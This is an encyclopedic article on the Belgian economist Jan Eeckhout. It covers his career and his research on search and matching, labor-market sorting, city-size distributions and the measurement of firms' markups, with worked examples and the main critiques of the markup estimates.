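# Jan Eeckhout: academic career and research on labor markets, market power and technology

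## Education and first research, 1992 to 1999

Jan Eeckhout is a Belgian economist who works on labor markets, cities and the power of large firms over prices and wages. Since 2008 he has been a research professor at Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona, funded by ICREA, a Catalan public institution that supports permanent research professorships at universities and institutes in Catalonia. Economists know him chiefly for estimates, made with Jan De Loecker and others, of how far firms price above their costs, and for *The Profit Paradox* (2021), a book about how thriving firms affect workers' pay and prospects. In 2025 he won the Jaume I Award for Economics, a Spanish prize. The jury singled out his work on market power as his most influential, according to UPF's news report on the ceremony (2025), but also cited his contributions to growth and game theory, the kind of theory with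 which he began his career.

Eeckhout took a degree in engineering and economics at KU Leuven in 1992 and a master's in economics at Manchester in 1993, then went to the London School of Economics (LSE) for a doctorate. Before finishing it, he was a lecturer at the LSE in 1996–97 and an assistant professor at UPF in the fall of 1997. The LSE awarded the doctorate in 1998, and he spent 1998–99 back at UPF as a Marie Curie fellow of the European Commission. These dates come from his curriculum vitae. His Academia Europaea member profile, which he last edited himself, lists the same posts.

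Eeckhout's 1998 thesis, *Perfect matching and search in economic models*, is about markets in which each trade is between one buyer and one seller. In the first part, people need time to find each other. The second part leaves out this delay and lets people choose their own characteristics, as a worker does by acquiring skills. Eeckhout shows that when jobs differ in rank, people spend too much on reaching a better one. He also presents a model of education that can have more than one equilibrium if there are spillovers in production, which are benefits that others receive without paying for them. RePEc Genealogy, a register of economists' doctoral advisers that users can amend, lists Kevin Roberts as his adviser.

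### Who works with whom, and who keeps the gains

Eeckhout's thesis addresses who works with whom, the first of two questions that recur in his research. Economists call this pattern sorting, which includes, for instance, whether the most able workers end up in the most productive firms. In positive assortative matching, high types pair with high types and low types with low types, where a "type" is a person's or a firm's quality reduced to a single number.

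This pattern raises total output when production has complementarity, meaning that improving one partner adds more output if the other partner is also better. For example, suppose there is one worker and one firm of each of two types, 1 and 2, and each pair's output is the product of its types. Pairing like with like yields 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, while mixed pairs yield 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Replacing the type 1 worker with the type 2 worker raises output from 2 to 4 at the better firm, but only from 1 to 2 at the weaker firm.

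A different production rule can reverse the result. If a pair's output is the sum of its types, both arrangements yield 6. If output is the larger of the two types, pairing like with like yields 3 and mixing yields 4, so a planner would mix types.

Gary Becker established the general rule in 1973, for marriage. Chade, Eeckhout and Smith (2015), in *Search and Matching Models in Microeconomics*, restate it for any two groups that pair off. Write f(x, y) for the output of a pair of types x and y. Positive assortative matching maximizes total output, however many people there are of each type, if and only if

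f(x′, y′) + f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y) + f(x, y′) whenever x′ > x and y′ > y.

This condition is called supermodularity, the mathematical form of complementarity. A competitive market reaches the same pairing without a planner. In the example, the better firm would pay up to 2 units more for the better worker, and the weaker firm only up to 1 more, so the better firm hires the better worker and the gap between the two wages is between 1 and 2. Conversely, observed sorting can be evidence of complementarity, an inference Eeckhout and Kircher later took up in *Identifying Sorting* (2011).

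The wage gap in the example also bears on the second question, who keeps the gains, because two firms compete for each worker and their bids limit how much either can keep. Much of Eeckhout's later work concerns markets where competition is weaker. A firm has market power as a seller if it can keep its price above marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, without losing its customers. The basic measure is the markup, which is price divided by marginal cost. A product with a marginal cost of 10 and a price of 16 has a markup of 1.6. Monopsony is the corresponding power over workers. An employer has it if it can pay workers less than the revenue they add, say 20 an hour to someone who brings in 30, because they have few other employers to choose from.

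In an interview for the newspaper *La Vanguardia*, Eeckhout said that the more a firm earns, the worse it pays, contrary to what elementary logic leads people to think (Amiguet, 2021, *Si te dan algo gratis en internet, la mercancía eres tú*). He attempted to measure this some twenty years after his thesis.

### Search among ranked partners

In Becker's market, everyone can see every possible partner at once. Real job seekers and employers face search frictions, the time and cost of finding a job or a worker, which lead people to accept imperfect matches. Eeckhout analyzed how these frictions affect sorting in his first major paper, *Bilateral Search and Vertical Heterogeneity*, which he circulated at the LSE in 1996 and published in the *International Economic Review* in 1999. "Bilateral search" means that both sides are looking and either can refuse a match. "Vertical heterogeneity" means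 that some partners are better than others and everyone ranks them the same way.

People in this kind of model meet possible partners one at a time, by chance. They share the same beliefs about who is still looking and how that pool will change. At each meeting, both people decide whether to accept or keep searching, and a match forms only if both accept. Chade and colleagues group Eeckhout's paper with models in which partners cannot bargain over the split, so the two types alone determine what each person gets. Without frictions, sorting in such a market does not require complementarity. Everyone wants the best partner, but only the best can get one, so the next best match with each other, and so on down the ranking.

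With frictions, the decision comes down to a threshold: accept anyone who is worth at least as much as the prospect of further search. Lones Smith's version of the model, which Chade and colleagues set out, is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that types run evenly from 0 to 1, that a match is worth the partner's type, and that an identical newcomer replaces everyone who leaves. A person whom everybody would accept then sets the threshold w so that

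r w = ρ (1 − w)² / 2,

where r is the rate at which people discount the future and ρ is the number of meetings per year. The left side is the yearly cost of waiting. The right side is the expected yearly gain from meeting someone better than w. With two meetings a year and a discount rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.8.

Everyone ranked above 0.8 faces the same calculation, so they accept only one another. People ranked just below 0.8 would like to match with them but are rejected. The best partner they can hope for ranks just under 0.8, and repeating the calculation for the remaining population puts their threshold at about 0.62. The next threshold is about 0.47. The market therefore splits into classes that match only among themselves, and a person ranked 0.79 has the same prospects as one ranked 0.63 but much worse prospects than one ranked 0.81.

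Slower search makes the classes wider. With one meeting every five years, the top class would extend down to 0.5. As the delays vanish, each class shrinks toward a single rank. Eeckhout proves that, as frictions disappear, his own more general model likewise reproduces the exact pairing of Becker and of the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley.

He also finds that classes appear when payoffs are "multiplicatively separable", meaning that a person's payoff is some function of their own type times some function of the partner's type. The product rule in the two-worker example is of this kind. A person's own type then multiplies the values of accepting and waiting by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Two people with the same options therefore choose the same threshold, whatever their own quality. In the 1996 version, Eeckhout adds that the division into classes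 holds only in a steady state, where the mix of people searching stays constant.

Eeckhout calls the outcomes for many other payoffs "surprisingly odd". The set of partners a person can match with may have a gap in it. If the payoff is the sum of the two types, with the same meeting and discount rates, a top-ranked person does well in any match and loses more by waiting, while the gain from a better partner is the same for everyone. People at the top are so much better off matching early that they are less choosy than those in the tier below. A person of type 1 accepts partners down to about 0.708, while a person of type 0.8 accepts no one below about 0.724. Someone of type 0.715 can therefore match with the very best and with people near their own rank, but not with those at 0.8.

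Chade and colleagues give the condition that rules out such holes when the drawback of search is delay. The proportional gain from a better partner must rise with a person's own type, so that people at the top have a reason to wait for one. This condition is stronger than supermodularity, so search frictions make orderly sorting harder to get, even when everyone agrees on who is best.

Eeckhout's other main result is that the equilibrium is unique and that players can reach it by iterated strict dominance. This procedure removes every strategy that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do, then repeats with the remaining strategies. In the case with classes, the reasoning starts at the top. The best people know that everyone will accept them, which determines their threshold. The next class can then take that threshold as given.

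The 1996 result assumes common beliefs about the population. It shows uniqueness for a given set of beliefs, which does not rule out more than one steady state in the same market. Kenneth Burdett and Melvyn Coles found two in a 1997 example with just two types. If high types are a minority and accept only each other, they pair off slowly and accumulate in the pool of searchers, which makes it worthwhile to wait for one. If they accept everyone, they leave the pool sooner and become too scarce there to be worth waiting for.

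Eeckhout was one of several economists working on the problem in the 1990s, and Chade and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results overlap. Smith called the classes "block segregation" and pointed out how poorly they fit the facts, while Burdett and Coles read them as a parable of marriage and social class. Eeckhout's version seems most distinctive for its generality, since the uniqueness result does not depend on the form of the payoffs. The bigger limitation for labor markets is the fixed split, which prevents a worker whom a good firm would turn down at the going rate from offering to work for less. Robert Shimer and Smith built search models with bargaining in 2000, and Chade and colleagues regard these as the proper extension of Becker's theory.

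### Why followers stay behind

While still working on matching, Eeckhout began a project with the economist Boyan Jovanovic on inequality between firms in productivity and size. It appeared first as a working paper, *Inequality* (1998), and then in the *American Economic Review* as *Knowledge Spillovers and Inequality* (2002). The article is about firms copying knowledge that other firms created. In lecture slides on the article, also titled *Knowledge Spillovers and Inequality*, Perla (2011) summarizes the usual view that such copying makes firms more equal because it helps less productive firms catch up.

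Eeckhout and Jovanovic accept that copying helps followers, but add that a firm that can copy has less reason to invest in its own know-how. Suppose an investment would raise a firm's know-how by 10 units. A leader with nobody to copy gains all 10. A follower that moves up the ranking has less left to learn from the firms ahead, and if it loses 4 units of free know-how as a result, its net gain is only 6. It will therefore invest less and rely partly on what other firms know. In the model, this free riding outweighs the catching up, and the inequality between firms is permanent. The gap is wider when spillovers are larger and easier to obtain.

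The 1998 version applies the idea to a known puzzle about investment. Tobin's q is the ratio of the market value of a firm's capital to the cost of replacing it. Average q measures this ratio for the firm's whole stock of capital, and marginal q measures it for one additional unit. Under standard assumptions, including constant returns to scale and perfect capital markets, the two should be equal. In the data, a unit of capital is worth less in big firms than in small ones. The usual explanation is that small firms cannot raise enough money and therefore invest too little. Eeckhout and Jovanovic assume perfect capital markets and still reproduce the pattern, because small firms rely more on copying. One more unit of capital produces the same in every firm, but a small firm's capital looks more productive on average because part of its output comes from knowledge it did not pay for.

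Small firms may still have trouble borrowing, but the gap in values alone cannot show whether they do, because either of two different causes would produce it.

In the 2002 article, Eeckhout and Jovanovic also ask whom firms copy. Copying is "directed" if followers can pick out the firms most worth imitating, and undirected if they pick up knowledge from other firms more or less at random. Directed copying makes staying behind more attractive and so widens the gap between firms. Using company accounts from the Compustat database and patent citations, Eeckhout and Jovanovic found that copying is highly undirected. Their model implies that firms are less unequal than they would be if followers could choose to copy the leaders.

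## Research on sorting and cities, 2000 to 2018

Eeckhout moved to the University of Pennsylvania as an assistant professor in 2000. He visited New York University's Stern School of Business in 2006–07 and became an associate professor with tenure at Penn in 2007. He began a permanent ICREA post at UPF in 2008, and Penn voted to make him a full professor in 2010. He was also a professor at University College London (UCL) from 2011 to 2019. These dates come from his Academia Europaea profile.

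Eeckhout's bylines show that some of his appointments overlapped. His *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities: Reply* (2009) gives both Penn and ICREA-UPF as his address, and Eeckhout and Kircher's *Supplement to "Assortative Matching with Large Firms"* (2018) gives both UPF and UCL. According to an undated biography from CREI, a Barcelona research center, he has also been the Louis A. Simpson Visiting Professor at Princeton and a visiting scholar at MIT. ICREA's 2016 profile mentions MIT but not Princeton, so he had been to MIT by then and probably went to Princeton later.

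At Penn he won the Kravis Award for undergraduate teaching in 2002 and 2005, and he edited the *International Economic Review* from 2008 to 2011. The European Research Council (ERC) funded his research on sorting from 2008 to 2013 with a Starting Grant, which is for early-career researchers. He received an Advanced Grant, for established researchers, in 2014. It funded research on labor market risk and the diversity of skills, according to UPF's *Jan Eeckhout achieves an ERC Advanced Grant* (2025). Academia Europaea elected him a member in 2014, and he is a fellow of the European Economic Association.

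Eeckhout did most of his work on sorting with coauthors, most closely with the economist Philipp Kircher. He wrote *Matching Information* (2018) with Hector Chade, and a survey of search and matching (2017) with Chade and Lones Smith. Several results above come from the survey's 2015 version. He and Xi Weng studied learning and experimentation in *Common Value Experimentation* (2015) and *Assortative Learning*, which they presented in 2010 and published in 2022. These titles and dates come from his RePEc publication list.

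### The sizes of American cities

In his best-known article on cities, Eeckhout tries to reconcile two regularities. Zipf's law is that the populations of the largest cities are inversely proportional to their rank, so the second city should have half as many people as the first, and the third city a third as many. In 2000 New York had 2.2 times the population of Los Angeles and 2.8 times that of Chicago. Gibrat's law is that a city's growth rate does not depend on its size.

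If chance multiplies each city's population every year by a factor such as 1.03 or 0.99, regardless of the city's size, populations approach a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This happens because the logarithm of each population is a sum of many small random terms, and such sums approach the normal distribution. On a logarithmic scale, most places are then in the middle and few are at either end. Zipf's law implies a Pareto distribution, in which places become more numerous the smaller they are, so this kind of growth does not lead to Zipf's law by itself.

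Earlier studies could not easily tell the two apart because they looked only at the largest places, typically the top 135 cities or the metropolitan areas. In *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities* (2004), Eeckhout used the 2000 census, which covered 25,359 cities, towns and villages with 74% of the US population. They ranged from one inhabitant to eight million, with a median of 1,338. He found that the whole distribution is close to lognormal, with a mean log population of 7.28 and a standard deviation of 1.75. A lognormal distribution with these values puts about two-thirds of places between 250 and 8,400 inhabitants.

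The lognormal distribution fits the data closely but not exactly. Eeckhout compared the share of places below each size with the share the lognormal predicts, and the largest gap was 0.0189. He reports a p-value of 1% and treats it as support, although a value that low ordinarily counts against the proposed distribution. He attributes the low value to the large sample, which exposes even tiny deviations, and to state laws and Census Bureau choices that affect which very small settlements count as places.

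Eeckhout compared the 1990 and 2000 populations of 19,361 places. They grew by about 10% on average, and their size had no statistically significant effect on growth. The smallest places were a partial exception, with somewhat lower and more variable growth.

Zipf's law can still appear to hold among the largest cities because the Pareto and lognormal curves both slope downward there and look much alike. But Eeckhout points out that the estimated exponent rises as the sample cutoff rises. This happens when a researcher fits a Pareto curve to the top of a lognormal distribution. If the data were Pareto, the exponent would be the same at any cutoff.

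He also gives an economic explanation for the pattern, using a model in which workers move freely between cities whose productivity rises and falls at random. A larger population makes firms more productive, because knowledge spreads faster, but it also lengthens commutes. When a city becomes more productive, people move there until higher housing costs and congestion cancel the advantage, and the resulting growth does not depend on the city's size.

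Researchers still disagreed about the size distribution of the largest cities. In *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities: Comment*, Levy (2009) argued that the top 0.6% of places, about 150 cities with more than 23% of the population, depart dramatically from the lognormal distribution and follow a Pareto (power law) distribution.

Eeckhout replied that Levy had relied mainly on a graph of log rank against log size, which magnifies the top of the ranking: the step from rank 1 to rank 10 takes up as much space as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. He admitted that when he first saw the graph, he too thought the tail did not fit. But when he drew a 5% confidence band around the lognormal, which allowed a gap of 0.0056, or 142 ranks either way, the largest cities were inside it. He added that the far tail of a lognormal this spread out is hard to distinguish from a Pareto tail.

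A band of 142 ranks is a weak test when the dispute is over 150 cities. For example, the fitted lognormal implies about two places with more than a million people, while the census counted nine, and that difference is well within the band. The band is much stricter for the rest of the distribution, where the 0.0189 gap from 2004 is more than three times what it allows. Eeckhout's reply therefore shows that Levy's graph was misleading, but not that the lognormal describes the largest cities well.

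Giesen and Suedekum (2012), in *The Size Distribution Across All "Cities"*, found that a curve with a lognormal middle and Pareto tails fit city sizes very well, whether they used census places or clusters defined by economic criteria. Their model keeps growth independent of city size and adds the creation of new cities. Eeckhout's main result has held up better than his claim about the tail. Berliant and Watanabe (2015) still called his work the most compelling empirical work in the area.

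### What wages reveal about sorting

By the 2000s, economists in several countries had records that followed workers from one employer to the next. To find out whether able workers were at productive firms, many used a method that John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis had introduced in 1999. Apart from characteristics such as experience, it splits the logarithm of a wage into a part that the worker carries from job to job and a part that the firm pays to everyone:

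log wage = worker effect + firm effect + error.

Researchers then used the correlation between the two effects to measure sorting. Studies of France, the United States, Denmark and Brazil found small or negative correlations, and many economists concluded that positive sorting was unimportant.

Eeckhout and Kircher objected that the method assumes a better firm pays every worker more, which is not true in a matching model. Suppose workers and firms have ranks from 0 to 1, and a pair's output is 800 times the product of their ranks. Without frictions, each worker pairs with a firm of the same rank, and they split the output evenly. A worker ranked 0.5 earns 100, and a firm ranked 0.7 makes a profit of 196.

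Suppose this worker and this firm meet by chance. Together they can produce 280, more than the 200 the worker would produce at a firm ranked 0.5. But their ideal matches would give the worker 100 and the firm 196, or 296 in total, so pairing up costs them 16. If they share this loss equally, the worker earns 92. At a firm ranked 0.3, output is only 120 and the ideal matches are worth 100 and 36, so the worker again earns 92. The wage is highest at the firm that suits the worker and lower at firms ranked above or below it. The better firm pays less because it gives up the chance of a better worker. If waiting would cost the worker and the firm 10 each, both accept the match, because the combined cost of 20 exceeds the loss of 16.

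The same wages could come from an economy with the opposite sorting. In one such economy, output is 800x(1 − y) + 800y, where x is the worker's rank and y is the firm's rank. Better firms still produce more, but they gain less from a good worker, so the best workers go to the least productive firms. Eeckhout and Kircher give the example of consultants, the best of whom may be most useful to the firms doing worst. A worker ranked 0.8 earns at most 256 in both economies, at a firm ranked 0.8 in one and at a firm ranked 0.2 in the other. Wages show which firms hire the best-paid workers, but not whether those firms are the most productive. In the model, every economy with positive sorting has a counterpart with negative sorting and the same wages. Data on the profit from each job would distinguish the two, but firms usually report profits only for the whole business.

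Wages can still be used to measure how much sorting matters. Workers accept any job that pays at least what waiting is worth, so the gap between a worker's highest and lowest wage measures the cost of search, which is 10 in the example. The range of firms the worker accepts, about 0.22 on either side of the worker's own rank, then shows how quickly output falls away from the ideal match. If the range were only 0.1 either way with the same wage gap, mismatch would have to lose five times as much output, and the 800 in the production rule would be 4,000. With the original 800, random pairing would lose an average of 67 units per pair, whether sorting is positive or negative.

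This also explains why the standard regressions fail. A slightly better firm pays more to workers who rank above it and less to those who rank below it. If ranks are evenly spread, these differences cancel, so the estimated firm effect is the same for all firms except those near the ends of the ranking. The correlation is then about zero even though sorting is strong, which makes a correlation near zero poor evidence that sorting is absent. With other distributions of ranks, the estimated firm effect can rise or fall with the firm's true quality. Other economists had already seen such failures in simulations, and Eeckhout and Kircher worked out the cause.

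Eeckhout and Kircher's proofs rely on a simple two-period model and on records long enough to average out all noise. Their result about the direction of sorting also depends on waiting having a fixed cost. If the cost instead comes from receiving income later, higher types lose more by waiting, and wages contain some information about the direction. Eeckhout and Kircher say that this would be hard to detect when people are patient.

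The single-peaked wage also depends on the model's other assumptions. Borovičková and Shimer (2024), in *Assortative Matching and Wages*, allow each match to turn out better or worse than expected from the worker's and employer's types. In their model, people are selective about which matches they accept, and a worker's average log wage then rises with the employer's productivity, while able workers still tend to work at productive firms. The 2011 article is best read as a warning about what economists can prove from wages alone, since it contains no evidence that real wages peak in this way.

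### More workers or better workers

In Becker's theory, each firm employs one worker. Real employers also decide how many people to hire, and may prefer several average workers to one excellent one. In *Assortative Matching with Large Firms*, Eeckhout and Kircher (2018) model the choice of worker quality and quantity together and generalize Becker's condition for sorting. The working version with the same title, Eeckhout and Kircher (2012), already contains the derivation.

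Output is F(x, y, l, r), where x is the workers' skill, y is the firm's quality, l is the number of workers and r is the firm's own resources, such as managers' time. Doubling both l and r doubles output. Each firm chooses the skill and number of workers that maximize output minus wages. At the best choice, the last worker hired adds exactly one wage to output, and slightly more skill adds exactly what it costs in higher pay. Better firms hire better workers if

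F₁₂ F₃₄ ≥ F₂₃ F₁₄.

The subscripts number the four inputs in order, and each term measures the complementarity between two of them:

- F₁₂ is large if skilled workers add more at better firms, as in Becker's theory.
- F₃₄ is large if an extra worker adds more when managers have more time.
- F₂₃ is large if better firms gain more from each extra worker.
- F₁₄ is large if skilled workers gain more from managers' time.

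If the inequality is reversed, better firms hire less-skilled workers. This can happen when good firms are especially good at running a large workforce and skilled workers need a lot of supervision. A good firm then does better with many less-skilled workers who need little supervision.

Sorting that is certain when each firm hires one worker can become indeterminate when firms hire many. If output is xy√(lr), the two types are multiplied as before, which would guarantee positive sorting with one worker per firm. With many workers per firm, both sides of the condition equal xy/4, so the model implies neither positive nor negative sorting. One worker of skill 2 is worth four workers of skill 1 at every firm, so no firm has a particular reason to prefer the more skilled worker.

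Eeckhout and Kircher use Walmart to illustrate negative sorting. Cash registers are easy to operate, and central information on sales and stock lets highly skilled managers supervise very large numbers of mostly low-skilled workers. In management consulting, by contrast, good managers and good junior staff make each other more productive, so sorting is positive. The best consulting firms are only moderately larger than their rivals because training takes up managers' time. The model implies that if information technology makes good managers better at supervising many workers, the biggest firms grow larger relative to small ones.

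These are illustrations, and the 2012 version does not estimate the four terms for either industry. The model also adds up the output of different kinds of workers within a firm, so one kind cannot make another more productive. Eeckhout and Kircher acknowledge that this assumption is restrictive and say they need it to solve the model. In a 2021 corrigendum, Eeckhout, Kircher and colleagues corrected the sign of a condition in the extensions that add capital investment. The error does not affect the condition above.

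More recently, Lopes and Toledo (2026) studied workers' positions within firms. In *Firm Structure and Occupational Sorting*, they followed workers in Germany who moved to higher-paying firms. On average, these workers had more colleagues who earned less than they did at the new firm, but their relative rank in its wage distribution was lower. Whether this is positive or negative sorting depends on which of the two measures one uses.

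Eeckhout's survey of the field, *Sorting in the Labor Market* (2018), also emphasizes firm size. He argues that economists can infer from sorting patterns the technology behind them and how it has changed in recent decades, though his own earlier result implies that they need more than wage data to do so.

### Skills in large cities

The 2004 article was about the number of people in each city, while *Spatial Sorting* (Eeckhout, Pinheiro and Schmidheiny, 2014) examined which people live there. Wages are higher in large cities, but some of the extra pay only makes up for more expensive housing, so higher wages don't necessarily mean that workers there are more skilled.

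Eeckhout, Roberto Pinheiro and Kurt Schmidheiny inferred skills from wages and housing prices together. They reasoned that because people can move, two equally skilled workers should be equally well off wherever they live. Suppose everyone spends 24% of their budget on housing, as Morris Davis and François Ortalo-Magné estimated using a model based on Eeckhout's 2004 article. If housing costs twice as much in a large city as in a small one, a worker in the large city needs about 18% more pay to be equally well off, and only pay above that level indicates greater skill.

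A 2011 version of the article by Pinheiro, Schmidheiny and Eeckhout used wages from the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, and house prices from the census. In slides on the article, Eeckhout and colleagues compare cities of more than 2.5 million people with those of fewer than 1 million. Large cities have more than their share of both very skilled and very unskilled workers, while workers with mid-level skills are more common in small cities. Average skill is about the same in both.

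This pattern helps identify how skills combine in production. If the most skilled workers mainly made one another more productive, skill levels would be higher across the whole distribution in large cities. Large cities instead have larger shares of both very skilled and low-skilled workers, which fits what Eeckhout and colleagues call "extreme-skill complementarity", in which highly skilled workers and people who provide low-skilled services raise each other's productivity. For example, a surgeon who can pay for childcare and prepared meals has more hours for surgery, and the people who provide those services have more customers willing to pay. In the 2010 version, Eeckhout and colleagues call the pull of large cities on the very skilled the "Sinatra" effect and the pull on the least skilled the "Eminem" effect.

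The method estimates skill from people's standard of living, so anything else that makes a city attractive can distort the estimates. Some workers may accept a lower standard of living in New York because they like the city or have family there. The method would underestimate their skill, making the lower tail of the skill distribution in large cities look thicker.

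## Measuring market power and its effect on wages, 2017 to 2024

In 2017 Eeckhout turned from sorting to how much firms gain at the expense of customers and workers when competition is weak. His main coauthor was Jan De Loecker, who had published a method with Frederic Warzynski in 2012 for estimating markups from company accounts. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2017), De Loecker and Eeckhout estimated that the average US markup had risen from 18% above marginal cost in 1980 to 67%. Gabriel Unger joined them for the published version (2020), which revised the estimates to 21% and 61%.

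In 2017 De Loecker and Eeckhout reported that smaller firms tended to have higher markups, but in 2020 they and Unger found higher markups at the larger firms within a market. De Loecker and Eeckhout had also used market power to explain a rise in capital's share of income, while the 2020 work with Unger used it to explain a fall.

### From company accounts to markups

Company accounts show sales and spending, but not marginal cost. De Loecker and colleagues infer it from an input that a firm can adjust within the year. The input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more of it. The markup is then

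markup = output elasticity × sales / spending on the input.

Suppose a firm has sales of 100, spends 70 on an input, and has an output elasticity of 0.85 for that input. Using 1% more of the input costs 0.70 and yields 0.85% more output, which is worth 0.85 at the current price. The firm's markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost, is 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21. If the firm spends only 53 on the input for the same sales, its markup is about 1.60. These markups are close to the estimated US averages for 1980 and 2016.

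The formula requires no assumptions about customers or how rivals compete, which makes it practical to use for a whole economy. It does rely on the assumption that firms minimize costs and cannot influence the price they pay for the input.

The main data are Compustat accounts of publicly traded US firms from 1955 to 2016. These firms are few, but they employed 29% of private-sector workers in 2000. The input is the "cost of goods sold", an accounting item that combines materials, energy and the labor that goes directly into production. De Loecker and colleagues estimate the elasticity of output with respect to this input for each broad sector and year, and weight each firm's markup by its sales.

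The average markup fell from a 1960s peak of 1.34 to 1.21 by 1980, then rose to 1.61 in 2016. The sales-weighted median did not change, while the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the increase in the average came from sales moving to firms with high markups. For example, if one firm has a markup of 1.1 and another has 2.0, the average rises from 1.19 to 1.37 when the second firm's share of sales goes from 10% to 30%, without either firm changing its markup. Most of this movement happened within industries, and no sector, including technology, had systematically more market power than the others.

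The size of the increase in the average markup depends on how firms are weighted. Suppose two firms each have sales of 100, but one spends 80 on inputs and the other 40. With an elasticity of 0.85, their markups are about 1.06 and 2.13, and the sales-weighted average is 1.59. Weighting by spending on inputs gives a lower average, 1.42, because the high-markup firm spends less on inputs. In the US data, weighting by the cost of goods sold roughly halves the rise. De Loecker and colleagues prefer sales weights because they capture the movement of sales toward high-markup firms.

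A high markup does not necessarily mean a high profit, since it may only cover fixed costs. Overhead rose from 15% to 21% of total costs, but the average profit rate after subtracting overhead and the cost of capital still rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to 8% in 2016. The stock market value of these firms also grew, from less than half their annual sales to more than one and a half times their annual sales.

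The economist Susanto Basu objected that such high markups would mean implausibly high profits. If every firm had a markup of 1.61 and its average cost equaled its marginal cost, profits would be 38% of sales. De Loecker and colleagues replied that this ignores fixed costs and the differences between firms. Including fixed costs lowers the implied profit rate to 20%, and also calculating it firm by firm lowers it to 5%, which is close to the measured rate.

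### Disputes over the estimates

James Traina argued in 2018 that variable costs should include overhead, such as advertising, sales staff and executives' pay. Suppose the firm in the first example also spends 18 on overhead at the start and 27 later. If all the overhead is variable and the elasticity of the combined input is 0.95, the markup rises only from 1.08 to 1.19.

When De Loecker and colleagues apply Traina's measure to their own data, they find a similar rise, from 1.08 to 1.18. They reply that the measure is closer to a profit rate than to a markup, and that its rise is also a sign of market power. When they treat overhead as an input to production that firms cannot adjust within the year, the average markup rises by 30 percentage points instead of 40. The disagreement is about how much overhead grows when a firm sells one more unit. Company accounts combine variable costs, such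 as a salesperson's commission, with mostly fixed ones, such as a head office.

Steve Bond, Arshia Hashemi, Greg Kaplan and Piotr Zoch raised a more basic problem in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* (2021). The formula needs the elasticity of physical output, but company accounts record only revenue. A firm with market power has to lower its price to sell more, so its revenue rises by a smaller percentage than its output. If it maximizes profit, it buys the input until the last 1% brings in what it costs. If the firm spends 53 on the input and has sales of 100, that 1% costs 0.53 and adds 0.53 to revenue, so the revenue elasticity is 0.53. The formula then gives 0.53 × 100/53 = 1, and it gives the same result for every such firm, whatever its true markup.

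In the 2020 article, the average markup follows a similar path if the elasticity is fixed at 0.85 for all firms and years. This is the article's best defense, because it shows that the rise comes from sales growing relative to spending on inputs, not from the estimated elasticities. It supports the trend as long as the true elasticity did not fall over the period, but it does not establish the level. Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti reached a similar conclusion in *Econometrica* in 2026. They found that financial data are good for measuring trends in markups and differences between firms, but that measuring the average level requires data on prices.

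David Autor and colleagues (2020) explained the growth of large firms differently. In their account of "superstar firms", the most productive firms gained market share, and the labor share (the part of national income paid to workers) fell because these firms spend little of their revenue on labor. De Loecker and colleagues accept that sales shifted this way, but attribute both the growth of large firms and the fall in the labor share to market power.

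Eeckhout notes in the slides for a January 2026 lecture, *Dominant Firms in the Digital Age*, that greater efficiency and greater market power can also occur together. If a firm's marginal cost falls from 10 to 6 and its price from 12 to 9.60, its customers pay less, but its markup rises from 1.2 to 1.6. With the old markup, the price would have fallen to 7.20.

The most damaging criticism so far is about which firms *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020) included. In a comment on the article, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the article's code dropped firms with missing data on capital or overhead. This restriction removed 27% of the observations, and the article did not mention it. Calculating a profit rate requires both items, but calculating a markup from sales and the cost of goods sold does not. Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS are among the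 companies that have not consistently reported overhead.

With these observations restored, the average markup rises more slowly until 2008, then climbs steeply to about the same level in 2016. Nearly all of the increase comes from finance and insurance. Accounts in this sector are misleading because Compustat counts interest received as sales but usually excludes interest paid from the cost of goods sold. This gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rises only from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35. The 2020 sample had already excluded most of the financial sector, so its rise to 1.61 came from the remaining firms.

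In an October 2025 reply, De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger attributed the different result to outliers in the pharmaceutical industry. Benkard and colleagues responded that dropping the whole industry makes little difference, and that De Loecker and his coauthors had removed only its low-markup firms. Benkard and colleagues are more convincing on this point, since a broad rise in markups should not depend on which part of one industry stays in the sample.

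The restored firms may not be comparable with the others. Their cost of goods sold is higher relative to sales, and firms that do not report overhead separately may include some of it in that cost, which would make their markups look too low. Benkard and colleagues looked for systematic problems with these observations and found none.

Some of the 2020 findings hold in the full sample excluding finance. Sales still shift toward high-markup firms, and markups at the top of the distribution still rise, though the increase in the top tenth is about half as large. But markups within existing firms fall on average, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakening of competition. Benkard and colleagues also report that the code for the main estimates omits the market-share controls that the article describes using to account for price differences.

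Eeckhout still used the original figures in his January 2026 slides. In a recent review article, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, he and De Loecker maintain that markups have risen and output elasticities have not. They also warn against relying on aggregate measures, because the same average markup can occur with different levels of output and welfare.

### How market power lowers wages

The markup formula, applied to labor, implies that workers' share of a firm's revenue equals the output elasticity of labor divided by the markup. With an elasticity of 0.6, a rise in the markup from 1.2 to 1.6 would reduce that share from 50% to 37.5%. The national labor share fell much less, from about 62% around 1980 to 56%. Across firms, De Loecker and colleagues found that a 10% higher markup was associated with a labor share only 2% to 2.4% lower. The formula predicts a labor share about 9% lower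 if the elasticity is the same. Fewer than a tenth of their observations include total pay, so this is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

Eeckhout studied wages more directly with Shubhdeep Deb, Aseem Patel and Lawrence Warren in *What Drives Wage Stagnation* (2022), which separates two ways market power reduces pay. Monopsony, or market power over workers, lowers pay at the firm that has it. Monopoly, or market power over customers, lowers pay across the economy. A firm that raises its price sells less and needs fewer workers. One firm doing this doesn't noticeably affect wages, but if many do, demand for labor falls, which lowers pay even at firms that charge competitive prices. Eeckhout therefore oversimplified when he told *La Vanguardia* that firms pay worse the more they earn.

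In the model, the two effects multiply:

wage = revenue per worker / (markup × markdown).

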